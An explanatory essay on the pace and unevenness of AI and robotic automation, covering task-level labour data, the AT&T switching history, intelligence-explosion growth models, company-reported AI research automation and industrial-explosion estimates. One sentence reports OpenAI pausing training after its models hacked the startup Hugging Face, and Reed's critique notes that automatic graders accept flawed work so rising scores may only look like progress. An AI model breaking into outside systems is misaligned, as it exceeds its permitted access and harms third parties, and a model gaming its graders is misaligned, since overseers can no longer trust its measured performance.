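# How fast AI agents and robots could automate work, and how evenly

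## What is being automated, and what "fast", "jagged" and "iterative" mean

Automation is the transfer of a task from people to machines. It has gone on for centuries. Combine harvesters took over threshing, software took over most of what typists and travel agents did, and industrial robots took over spot-welding in car plants. Artificial intelligence extends automation to work that used to require human thought, and AI-controlled robots may extend it to most manual work. People who study the subject disagree about the pace. Some expect machines to take over most human labour within a few years of AI automating its own research, while others expect the change to come piece by piece over decades. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about words, because "fast" and "automated" can each mean several different things.

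*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) defines automation as a firm's switch from labour to capital for a given task. Switching is profitable when a machine does the task at a lower cost than a worker, so it depends on wages and machine prices as well as on what machines can do. The task itself stays the same. Farmers, for example, first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Full automation means that machines can do every task production needs at a competitive cost, whether or not anyone uses them for every task.

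### Virtual and physical labour

Virtual labour is work that a remote worker can do entirely through a computer. An AI agent is an AI system that does such work by pursuing a goal over many steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. Physical labour needs a body or a machine acting on things at a particular place. The most relevant machine here is the embodied robot, which has sensors, moving parts and AI that chooses its actions. Older industrial robots lack such AI. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that factory arms have been stronger and more precise than any human arm for over half a century, but they had no vision or intelligence, so engineers had to program every motion in advance.

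Most occupations mix virtual and physical labour. An accountant reconciles ledgers, prepares tax returns and answers clients' questions virtually, and occasionally walks through a warehouse to check that the recorded stock exists. An electrician prices jobs, orders parts and fills in permit forms on a computer, but spends the rest of the day pulling cable, mounting panels and testing circuits. A nurse's notes, medication records and telephone advice are virtual work, while placing a drip, washing a patient and noticing that someone looks worse than an hour ago happen at the bedside.

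Even research mixes abstract reasoning with physical work. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett went through the 14 tasks that O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists for medical scientists. The most important is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. Erdil and Barnett guessed that six of the 14 tasks, and only one of the top five, need abstract reasoning alone. Their test is stricter than one for virtual labour, since it excludes planning a study, much of which a scientist can do at a desk. Handling samples, microscopes and chemicals would fail both tests.

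Estimates of how much work is virtual depend on what is counted, and *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) counts jobs. It classifies occupations by survey answers in O*NET, ruling out home working where, for instance, most workers were outdoors every day or the average worker used email less than once a month. It estimates that 37 percent of US jobs could be done entirely at home. Those jobs pay better than the rest, so they account for 46 percent of all US wages. The share of jobs is lower in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman regard 37 percent as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*.

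Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* counts tasks instead. It used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET as remote or in-person, with a small random sample checked by hand. About 34 percent of tasks were labeled remote. That share is close to Dingel and Neiman's figure, but only 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18 percent had all of their top three. The gap is likely because Dingel and Neiman wanted to know who could keep working in a pandemic, when a doctor seeing patients by video still counted as working.

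The task count is the better guide for forecasting the effects of AI agents, and it suggests that agents confined to a computer could do parts of very many jobs but all of rather few. Consistent with this, *Working with AI* (2025), an analysis of 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, found that most occupations include some information work to which AI applies. However, neither percentage is a share of output. Dingel and Neiman warn in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?* that jobs that can be done at home and jobs that can't probably depend on each other.

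### Ability, adoption and construction

A claim that automation will be fast may refer to how quickly AI's abilities improve, how quickly firms start using them, or how quickly industry can build the machines.

Murray's *How will AI automation hit* describes a test of AI ability by the MIT FutureTech group, in which workers judged AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based workplace tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. A related measure, the time horizon, is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The leading models' 60 percent time horizon on the MIT tasks was therefore about an hour and a half in spring 2024. The researchers gave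 the AI all the information each task needed, which a firm often cannot do, so the figures show what models can do under good conditions, not how much work they actually do.

Adoption, or diffusion, is the spread of a working technology through firms, households and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates it into steps: a method, such as a language model; a product, such as a code editor with a model inside; early adoption, such as individuals building simple apps with the editor; and adaptation, when people change what they do because the product exists. Each step can take a different amount of time. According to the summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he believes the effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly even if they are transformative.

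The pace of construction is the easiest of the three to overlook, since software needs almost no construction. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies, but an AI that could control any robot perfectly would at first be limited to the robots already built. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, estimates that building millions of perfect humanoid robots would take years. It estimates that computation per dollar doubles about every two years for AI chips, and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and a new factory takes one to two years to build.

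Adoption can lag decades behind ability, as it did with telephone switching. Early calls went through operators, who connected callers by plugging wires into a switchboard. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how machines replaced them at AT&T, then the dominant US telephone company. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little and worked no better than the operators. By 1917 the machines matched operators on speed and error rates, and AT&T began recommending them for large cities. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service reached 32 percent of the company's system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last manual exchange switched over in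 1978.

For the first 28 or so of those 89 years, the machine was not yet good enough for AT&T's purposes. Adoption took the other 61. AT&T had the money, scale and expertise, and it made its own equipment. But operators also timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped confused callers, so removing them meant redesigning all of that. Customers had to learn to dial. Exchanges had names, which a numeric dial could not transmit until someone thought of printing letters beside the digits. Even after AT&T had solved these problems, the savings in small exchanges were slight, so for decades the machine could do the task in much of rural America, but not at a competitive cost.

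One regulated monopoly is weak evidence for a general law, and Binder expects AI to follow a different pattern. He thinks the spread of AI workers will look more like the arrival of skilled labourers than the adoption of cars or trains, because a capable enough AI could fit into a workplace as a new employee does.

### From one task to a supply chain

The telephone also illustrates four things people can mean when they say a machine has automated something: a task, a job, an industry or a supply chain. Connecting calls was one task in the operator's job, which also included looking up numbers and dealing with faults. In the 1920 census, operators made up 65 percent of the telephone workers whose occupation was known. The industry also employed clerks, linemen and electricians, whom the mechanical switch did not replace and in some cases made more necessary. Its supply chain ran from the mines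 that supplied copper to the AT&T subsidiary that made the telephones and switchboards.

Moving from one of these levels to the next rarely takes only more of the same method. Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish tasks that stand alone from tasks that affect many others. The washing machine replaced hand laundering without many other changes. Barcode scanners replaced some checkout labour, but shops got the full benefit only with new inventory software, new packaging from suppliers and retrained staff. Matthias Mertens, who led the MIT study, expects models to be extremely capable at many tasks by the end of the decade without whole occupations disappearing. He says people and AI are more likely to divide the work in new ways.

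Automating a job does not determine what happens to employment either. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that mechanical switching eliminated most telephone operators' jobs in the cities that adopted it, but later cohorts of young women were as likely to be in work as before, in clerical and service jobs. Women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work a decade later.

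A supply chain is the hardest level to automate because each industry in it depends on the others. As *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) outlines, steel requires iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics; and a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. Economists track these dependencies with an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The detailed US table for 2017, which Binder uses, covers 402 industries. If robots ran 401 of them and the last still needed people, the supply of workers could limit output in every industry that depends on it. Economists call such a task a weak link: production cannot do without it, and it limits total output however cheap the other tasks become.

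### Jagged and iterative

Automation is jagged when, at a given moment, machines are strong on some tasks and weak on others that look equally hard to people. It is iterative when it proceeds through repeated rounds of deployment, correction and extension rather than in one sweep. Knowing whether automation is jagged does not tell you whether it is iterative, or the reverse, because jaggedness can be seen at a single moment while iteration can only be seen over time.

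The mechanisation of AT&T's whole network was both jagged and iterative. It was jagged because machines took over connecting calls while human operators still found numbers for callers, a task that looks no harder to a person. It was iterative because the machines arrived city by city, with improvements between rounds. The mechanisation of a single exchange could be jagged without being iterative, because the same tasks stayed with people but the switch-over happened in one night, after months of preparation.

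There is no good historical case of automation that is even across tasks, so the examples here are hypothetical. Binder imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. The machines for it to operate do not yet exist, so robots, chips and power stations would be built in successive rounds over several years. Automation would then be iterative but not jagged. In a thought experiment from Forethought's note, humanoid robots that can do every physical task as well as a person drop from the sky tomorrow. If enough of them landed, they would take over physical work evenly and at once, so automation would be neither jagged nor iterative.

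"Jagged" is only meaningful with a stated dimension, because AI performance can be uneven across one dimension and nearly smooth across another. In the MIT study, success rates ranged from below 50 percent on legal text tasks to above 70 percent on text tasks from installation, maintenance and repair. Performance varied much less with task length, as a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only six or seven percentage points. Iterative deployment can be fast or slow, since its rounds can be a month or a decade apart.

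### Four views of the pace

Much of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. For example, a company might run AI researchers on a fixed number of chips. If they find a way to do the same work with less computation, the same chips can run more researchers, or more capable ones, and these look for the next improvement. If each round makes the next one quicker, progress accelerates. This acceleration is called an intelligence explosion. The loop weakens if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the researchers' abilities, or if the researchers need experiments that their chips cannot run.

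The first view is that such an explosion will come soon after AI automates its own research, and that automation of most other work will follow within years. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tom Davidson, whom Jones and Tonetti cite on AI-driven explosive growth, have argued for versions of this view. They treat the speed at which AI's abilities improve as decisive.

A second group focuses on an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves and physical production accelerates. Binder and the Forethought researchers make this case, which depends on how quickly machines can build more machines.

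Jones and Tonetti, and Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expect growth to accelerate but think the large gains will be delayed by weak links, the tasks that machines still do badly. They too treat machines' ability as decisive, but they mean ability at the last of these tasks, however good machines become at the rest.

The fourth view is that AI will take over work gradually, over years or decades, as it is deployed across the whole economy. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor hold this view, as do Erdil and Barnett. On this view, the speed of adoption matters most. Erdil and Barnett, however, expect the process to end in greatly accelerated growth.

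Forethought expects an intelligence explosion to begin before an industrial one, since cognitive tasks are easier to automate. Binder's argument assumes no self-improvement beyond human level. Erdil and Barnett reject the idea that research will be automated first. They argue that a researcher's job takes such a wide range of skills that an AI able to do all of it could already do most other jobs, and that by then AI would already have taken over a large share of ordinary work.

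## The case that automating AI research brings rapid automation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design a better machine than people can. The present version of the argument starts from less. It needs only an AI that is good at AI research:

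1. AI systems learn to do the work of AI researchers.
2. Companies run many copies of them, so research effort grows with AI's own output instead of with hiring.
3. The extra effort produces better AI, which adds more effort, and progress speeds up.
4. The resulting systems learn to do most other virtual labour.
5. They turn to robotics, and physical labour follows.

The evidence for this is uneven. Companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and economists have a model of the feedback that is supported by some data. The claim that automating AI research would lead to the automation of other work rests mostly on argument.

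*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a company where AI takes over the coding, then the rest of the research. The automated researchers then build systems that outdo people at everything else. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), a critique of the whole argument, *AI 2027* estimates that it would take one year to get from fully automated coding to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task".

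*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a more cautious case. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. They ask what would happen if software improved while the stock of chips stayed roughly the same. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

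Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be among the first jobs automated. It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. Erdil and Barnett doubt that research will be automated so early.

AI could supply a very large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that number gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need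 about as much computing power to run as today's models, and that none of the capacity would be used to serve customers.

### When the loop speeds up

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. The standard model of this trade-off comes from work on economic growth that Jones published in 1995, long before he applied weak links to AI. In the version for AI,

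growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β)

leaving out a constant. A is the quality of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. E is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them a company can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Whether growth speeds up or slows down therefore depends on the ratio of the exponents, usually written r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

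Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues use their results. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. From there, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

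The table sets this case beside one in which λ is half as large and r is about 0.7.

| | r ≈ 1.4 | r ≈ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10.6 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 25 months |
| All nine | about 17 months | about 9 years |

The paper's main numerical result is that, with the higher r, progress becomes more than ten times as fast as it was at the start after nine doublings, within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This result assumes that AI already does all the research, that r stays constant, and that no other bottleneck appears.

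The estimate of r is shaky. The 90 percent credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, a rough proxy. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, and if it produced some of the gains attributed to researchers, the estimate of r is too high.

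The value of λ is a reason to suspect this. In the growth models that Ord describes, λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. A proper re-estimate would presumably change β too, so an r of 0.99 is no better a guess than 1.4, but the difference shows how much the result depends on one uncertain number.

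Some errors could instead make the model underestimate progress. Most estimates leave out improvements made after an AI system's initial training, such as better use of software tools. The model also counts researchers without accounting for their ability, and many mediocre researchers may not be able to do the work of one genius.

Progress could speed up at first even if r is below 1. The table starts both cases at today's pace, but replacing thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions would probably raise the pace immediately. The value of r determines whether the pace keeps rising after that. Eventually r must fall below 1, because software will run into physical limits. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains that accelerating growth is always just one part of an S-curve.

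### Chips, data and stubborn tasks

The equation leaves out everything research needs besides researchers, and computing power is probably the most serious omission. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion. More efficient software does not solve this, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the largest runs by the same factor. If small experiments are a good enough guide to large models, the constraint is much weaker. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed.

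Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends the idea of an explosion but concedes that some past improvements work better in models trained with more computing power and data. If holding computing power constant would have halved the rate of software progress, the estimate of r should be halved too, and that could "very plausibly block" the explosion. The right-hand column of the table shows this case.

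Forethought is less worried about running out of training data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. But better software, by definition, needs less data and computation to reach the same ability. In mathematics and coding, models already learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers.

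Forethought identifies two remaining problems. AI learned today's methods from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that people wrote, but no such material will exist for a method that an AI has just invented. Data better than the best human work is also harder to make than data that copies it. Forethought expects both problems to slow every round by a similar proportion, so the rounds would still get shorter. It would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

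Some research tasks may also resist automation and delay the rest. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes these bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will be bottlenecks or how much they will matter.

### How quickly the loop can turn

Taken literally, the equation gives an absurd result when r is above 1. Each doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the last, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. In the example, all the doublings after the ninth would finish within two months of it. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. He attributes the error to the equation treating improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the researchers better. In practice, somebody has to test the idea, build it into a new system and put that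 system to work. Ord calls the time for one round of this process the generation time.

If each trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only so many trips fit into a year, and AI's abilities cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each trip adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that make today's chips would take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the AI changes.

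This casts some doubt on the tenfold result. By the ninth doubling, software quality doubles every two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Either each new model would have to be about 64 times better than the last, or most of the improvement would have to come from shorter cycles, such as repeatedly updating the same model after its initial training. Chan and colleagues suggest such updates as a workaround but say it is unclear how much improvement they can produce.

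Ord thinks a plausible explosion would begin with progress speeding up as machines replace people and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can fall no further, progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off. Even this steady rate would be fast enough to support the argument for rapid automation because, as Ord points out, a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

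### How much AI research AI already does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it introduced an R&D Automation Index, which grades its AI research and development on a scale that Epoch AI devised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work. At AL5, it works with no human in the loop. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was at AL5.

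All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 74 percent as long, so it would go about a third faster. For example, Claude wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, by the company's own count, up from low single digits in January 2025. But people still have to review that code, and their reviewing is now the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

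In an assessment of its Mythos model, Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace of overall progress through more productive staff would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift, so that would mean about fortyfold. The AI safety group Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Redwood guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. If that is right and the fourfold figure is real, Anthropic's progress has already nearly doubled in speed, though Redwood doubts the fourfold figure.

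In an early September update on its efforts to automate research, OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that AI assists in practically all parts of the company and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. They also note that OpenAI documented GPT-6 failing some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

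Announcements of this kind are easy to read too much into. *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) for METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, points out that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from the slightest feedback to AI that improves itself with no human help. The paper looks instead for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI makes progress speed up without any growth in human labour, training chips or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues, citing this work, report that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

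Benjamin Todd came to a similar view from outside the companies in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much.

Even so, the number of AI workers is growing quickly. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. By August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. An agent is not equivalent to a researcher, so this figure confirms little beyond the growth in numbers.

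Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. It warns that an extreme explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

### From AI research to everything else

Reed argues that even if AI automates AI research, and the research then advances rapidly inside a company's data centres, the company would still not get an AI that could cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large firm. In his view, AI gets good at what it can practise, and practice requires problems and some way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Programming has both, because the internet is full of code and running a program is an easy way to test it.

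For most other work, the internet has descriptions of the task but no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares learning from such material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write compelling strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

Reed argues that simulated practice would not fill the gap, because the AI could not judge its own performance at a job it did not yet understand. Automatic graders are unreliable even in programming. Software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that such graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. The title of Reed's essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If an AI improved itself using tests in a data centre, its rising scores would only make it seem better at the work.

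Some of the information does not exist yet. For example, nobody knows whether customers will like a new restaurant until it opens and they do or don't come back. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them, at the pace firms adopt it.

Defenders of *AI 2027* reply that research takes long stretches of independent work in varied situations, and that the skills it builds should carry over to other jobs. They add that an AI that learns from very little data could pick up whatever else a new job required. Reed's examples count against the first reply, since years of training on code have not made models equally good at everything else.

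Forethought develops the second reply by distinguishing what a system has learned from how it learns. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first used to process text but also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savannah, and people now use it to do string theory. If automated researchers found a method that learned from as few examples as a person needs, they could apply it to jobs that the original AI was never trained on.

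Automating those jobs would still require real examples. Forethought proposes recording people's screens as they work and having them wear head-mounted cameras. Recording a thousand people in one occupation for four months would produce about 300 years of experience.

Reed anticipates part of this, doubting that automated researchers could tell a good general learning method from a bad one without a variety of real problems to test it on. Forethought suggests that they develop a method on tasks such as mathematics and coding, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as playing a video game or using an old government computer system. That is a good answer for virtual labour, where the tests can closely resemble the work, but a weaker one for work whose success depends on customers, enemies or patients.

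The two sides are partly talking about different goals. Reed is arguing against superintelligence in every field, but automation needs only an AI that does a job about as well and as cheaply as the person who does it now. Recordings of accountants could plausibly teach an AI to do ordinary accounts, whereas designing a better drone than anyone has built would still require watching prototypes crash. So his objection counts more against the year that *AI 2027* allows for reaching superhuman ability at everything than against the prediction that most office work will soon be automated.

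It does make the timetable less certain. The four-month estimate assumes that the whole world cooperates, but many firms treat their data as their main advantage over competitors. Forethought points out that AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects firms to agree to exclusive deals, in which an AI trained on a firm's data works only for that firm. It guesses that, where firms compete, AI would need no more than a year after the explosion to learn most of the work. Much of the case for rapid automation depends on that guess, which has far less evidence behind it than even the estimates of r.

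Robotics is the last step. Reed cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a scenario where data centres of automated researchers improve their own software until they can solve robotics along with everything else. The Transformer's success at controlling robots gives this some support, although Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a system could be superhuman at science and still not at handling objects. Even if the automated researchers solved robotics, people or machines would still have to build the robots.

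## The case that robots building robots brings rapid growth

Robots could do much of that building themselves, and the workforce would then grow with production instead of with the human population. Two detailed estimates of how fast this industrial explosion could run both give an early doubling time of about a year. In a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar sketch the whole course of an explosion from rough figures. Damon Binder uses government statistics to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting one of their two methods.

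### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work after cognitive work, partly because data on cognitive work is easier to get. Firms already have documents and meeting notes showing how office work is done, whereas recording physical tasks is expensive. Cognitive work in the fields that matter most, such as AI research, also covers a narrower range of tasks and avoids the frictions of the physical world. Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical automation to progress more slowly once it starts, partly because they guess that robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency, longer than AI software.

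Binder sees less of a gap in ability. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job would have to master real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could also learn to operate machines. He thinks the delay comes mostly from building the machines.

In the meantime, AI could direct people. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI can watch them, advise them in real time and redesign the whole factory's procedures. They estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, and Forethought's summary of the note puts the gain within a few years. The figure is the product of three guesses:

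- AI makes the average worker about twice as productive, close to the best workers today.
- AI makes the average firm about three times as productive, close to the best firms.
- The number of manual workers roughly doubles, as office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into physical work.

This multiplication assumes that machines and materials don't limit how much workers can produce. A steelworker following perfect instructions still cannot get more steel out of a furnace than it can melt. The factor of three for better-run firms also looks high. Binder uses US government data in which a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only part of that gap. The two figures measure productivity differently, but they are far apart.

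The next stage begins when robots can do all physical work, including making robots. No single robot would need to copy itself, because factories making parts and machines for one another could together produce another such set of factories. To estimate how long this would take, Davidson and Hadshar note that US manufacturing each year adds value equal to about half the value of its physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Factories that run day and night under better management might double it in a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar get a similar answer when they estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price and allow for the cost of new factories.

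The number of robots would double faster as robots became easier to make. In the US economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. For computer chips, a fifth of a doubling has been enough. Davidson and Hadshar have no trustworthy figure for robots, but they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, the first three take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots.

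Davidson and Hadshar expect the final stage to be nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small objects are faster to build than large ones. Nobody has made such machines, so biology is the only guide to their speed. Some bacterial populations double in hours, but bacteria may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the fastest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks.

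### A growth rate from a table of purchases

Binder starts from the input-output tables that the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Each column lists what an industry uses to make a dollar's worth of its product, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The method has worked well on at least one problem of this kind. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

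Labour is the one input that no industry today can manufacture. A second car plant is of little use if nobody is available to work in it. Partly for this reason, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Once robots and computer chips do the work, industries can produce labour too, and growth depends on how quickly they can together reproduce their own capital. The von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest rate they can sustain if the economy reinvests everything it makes and its industries are in the best proportions for growth.

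An invented economy with two industries, steel and machines, shows how this works. Building a machine takes two tonnes of steel. One machine can produce four tonnes of steel a year in a steel mill or build one new machine a year in a machine shop. Every machine needs an operator, and nothing wears out.

Suppose the economy has 150 machines and 150 human operators, with 50 of the machines in mills and 100 in shops. The mills produce 200 tonnes of steel a year, exactly enough for the shops to build 100 machines. With no one to operate them, the new machines stand idle and the economy stays the same size. If operators were free and unlimited, the economy would grow at a rate of 100/150, or 0.67 a year, and double in just over a year.

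The growth rate depends on how machines are split between mills and shops. With 100 machines in the mills and 50 in the shops, steel piles up, the shops build only 50 machines, and the growth rate is 0.33. With 30 in the mills and 120 in the shops, steel runs short, the shops build 60 machines, and the rate is 0.40. Growth is fastest with one-third of the machines in mills and two-thirds in shops, which gives this economy its von Neumann growth rate of 0.67.

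If the operators are robots, and each takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as a machine does, the 150 machines and their robots amount to as much capital as 165 machines. Yearly production is still worth 100 machines, so the growth rate falls slightly, to 100/165, or about 0.61 a year. If each robot took as much steel and machine time to build as a machine, the rate would fall to 0.33 and the economy would take about two years to double.

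*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation for 400 industries: 398 from the US table for 2017, plus robots and computing. Binder looks for the growth rate g that satisfies

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

where x lists the output of every industry. A·x is what industries use up in making other goods, such as the steel in the machines. D·x replaces capital that has worn out. The last term, g·B·x, is the new capital that lets every industry expand at rate g. The solution gives both the growth rate and the proportions that achieve it.

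### What Binder finds

With robot and computing costs included, the rate is between 0.56 and 1.26 a year, depending on how many hours the factories run. These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by the rate. At today's operating hours, the economy would double in 1.2 years. If every plant ran every hour of the year, it would double in about six and a half months, but Binder treats this as a theoretical maximum because tools wear out and equipment has to cool. If plants ran around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance, the rate would be 0.79.

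In an economy growing this fast, construction rises from about 5 percent of output today to 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17 percent. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear. Binder's result therefore doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. But machines would have to do a great deal of manual work. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that about a third of the tasks need movement and dexterity.

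Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and, by working nearly nonstop, replaces about four full-time workers. He also assumes that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking of about 130 workers. The second figure depends on how much computation would match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

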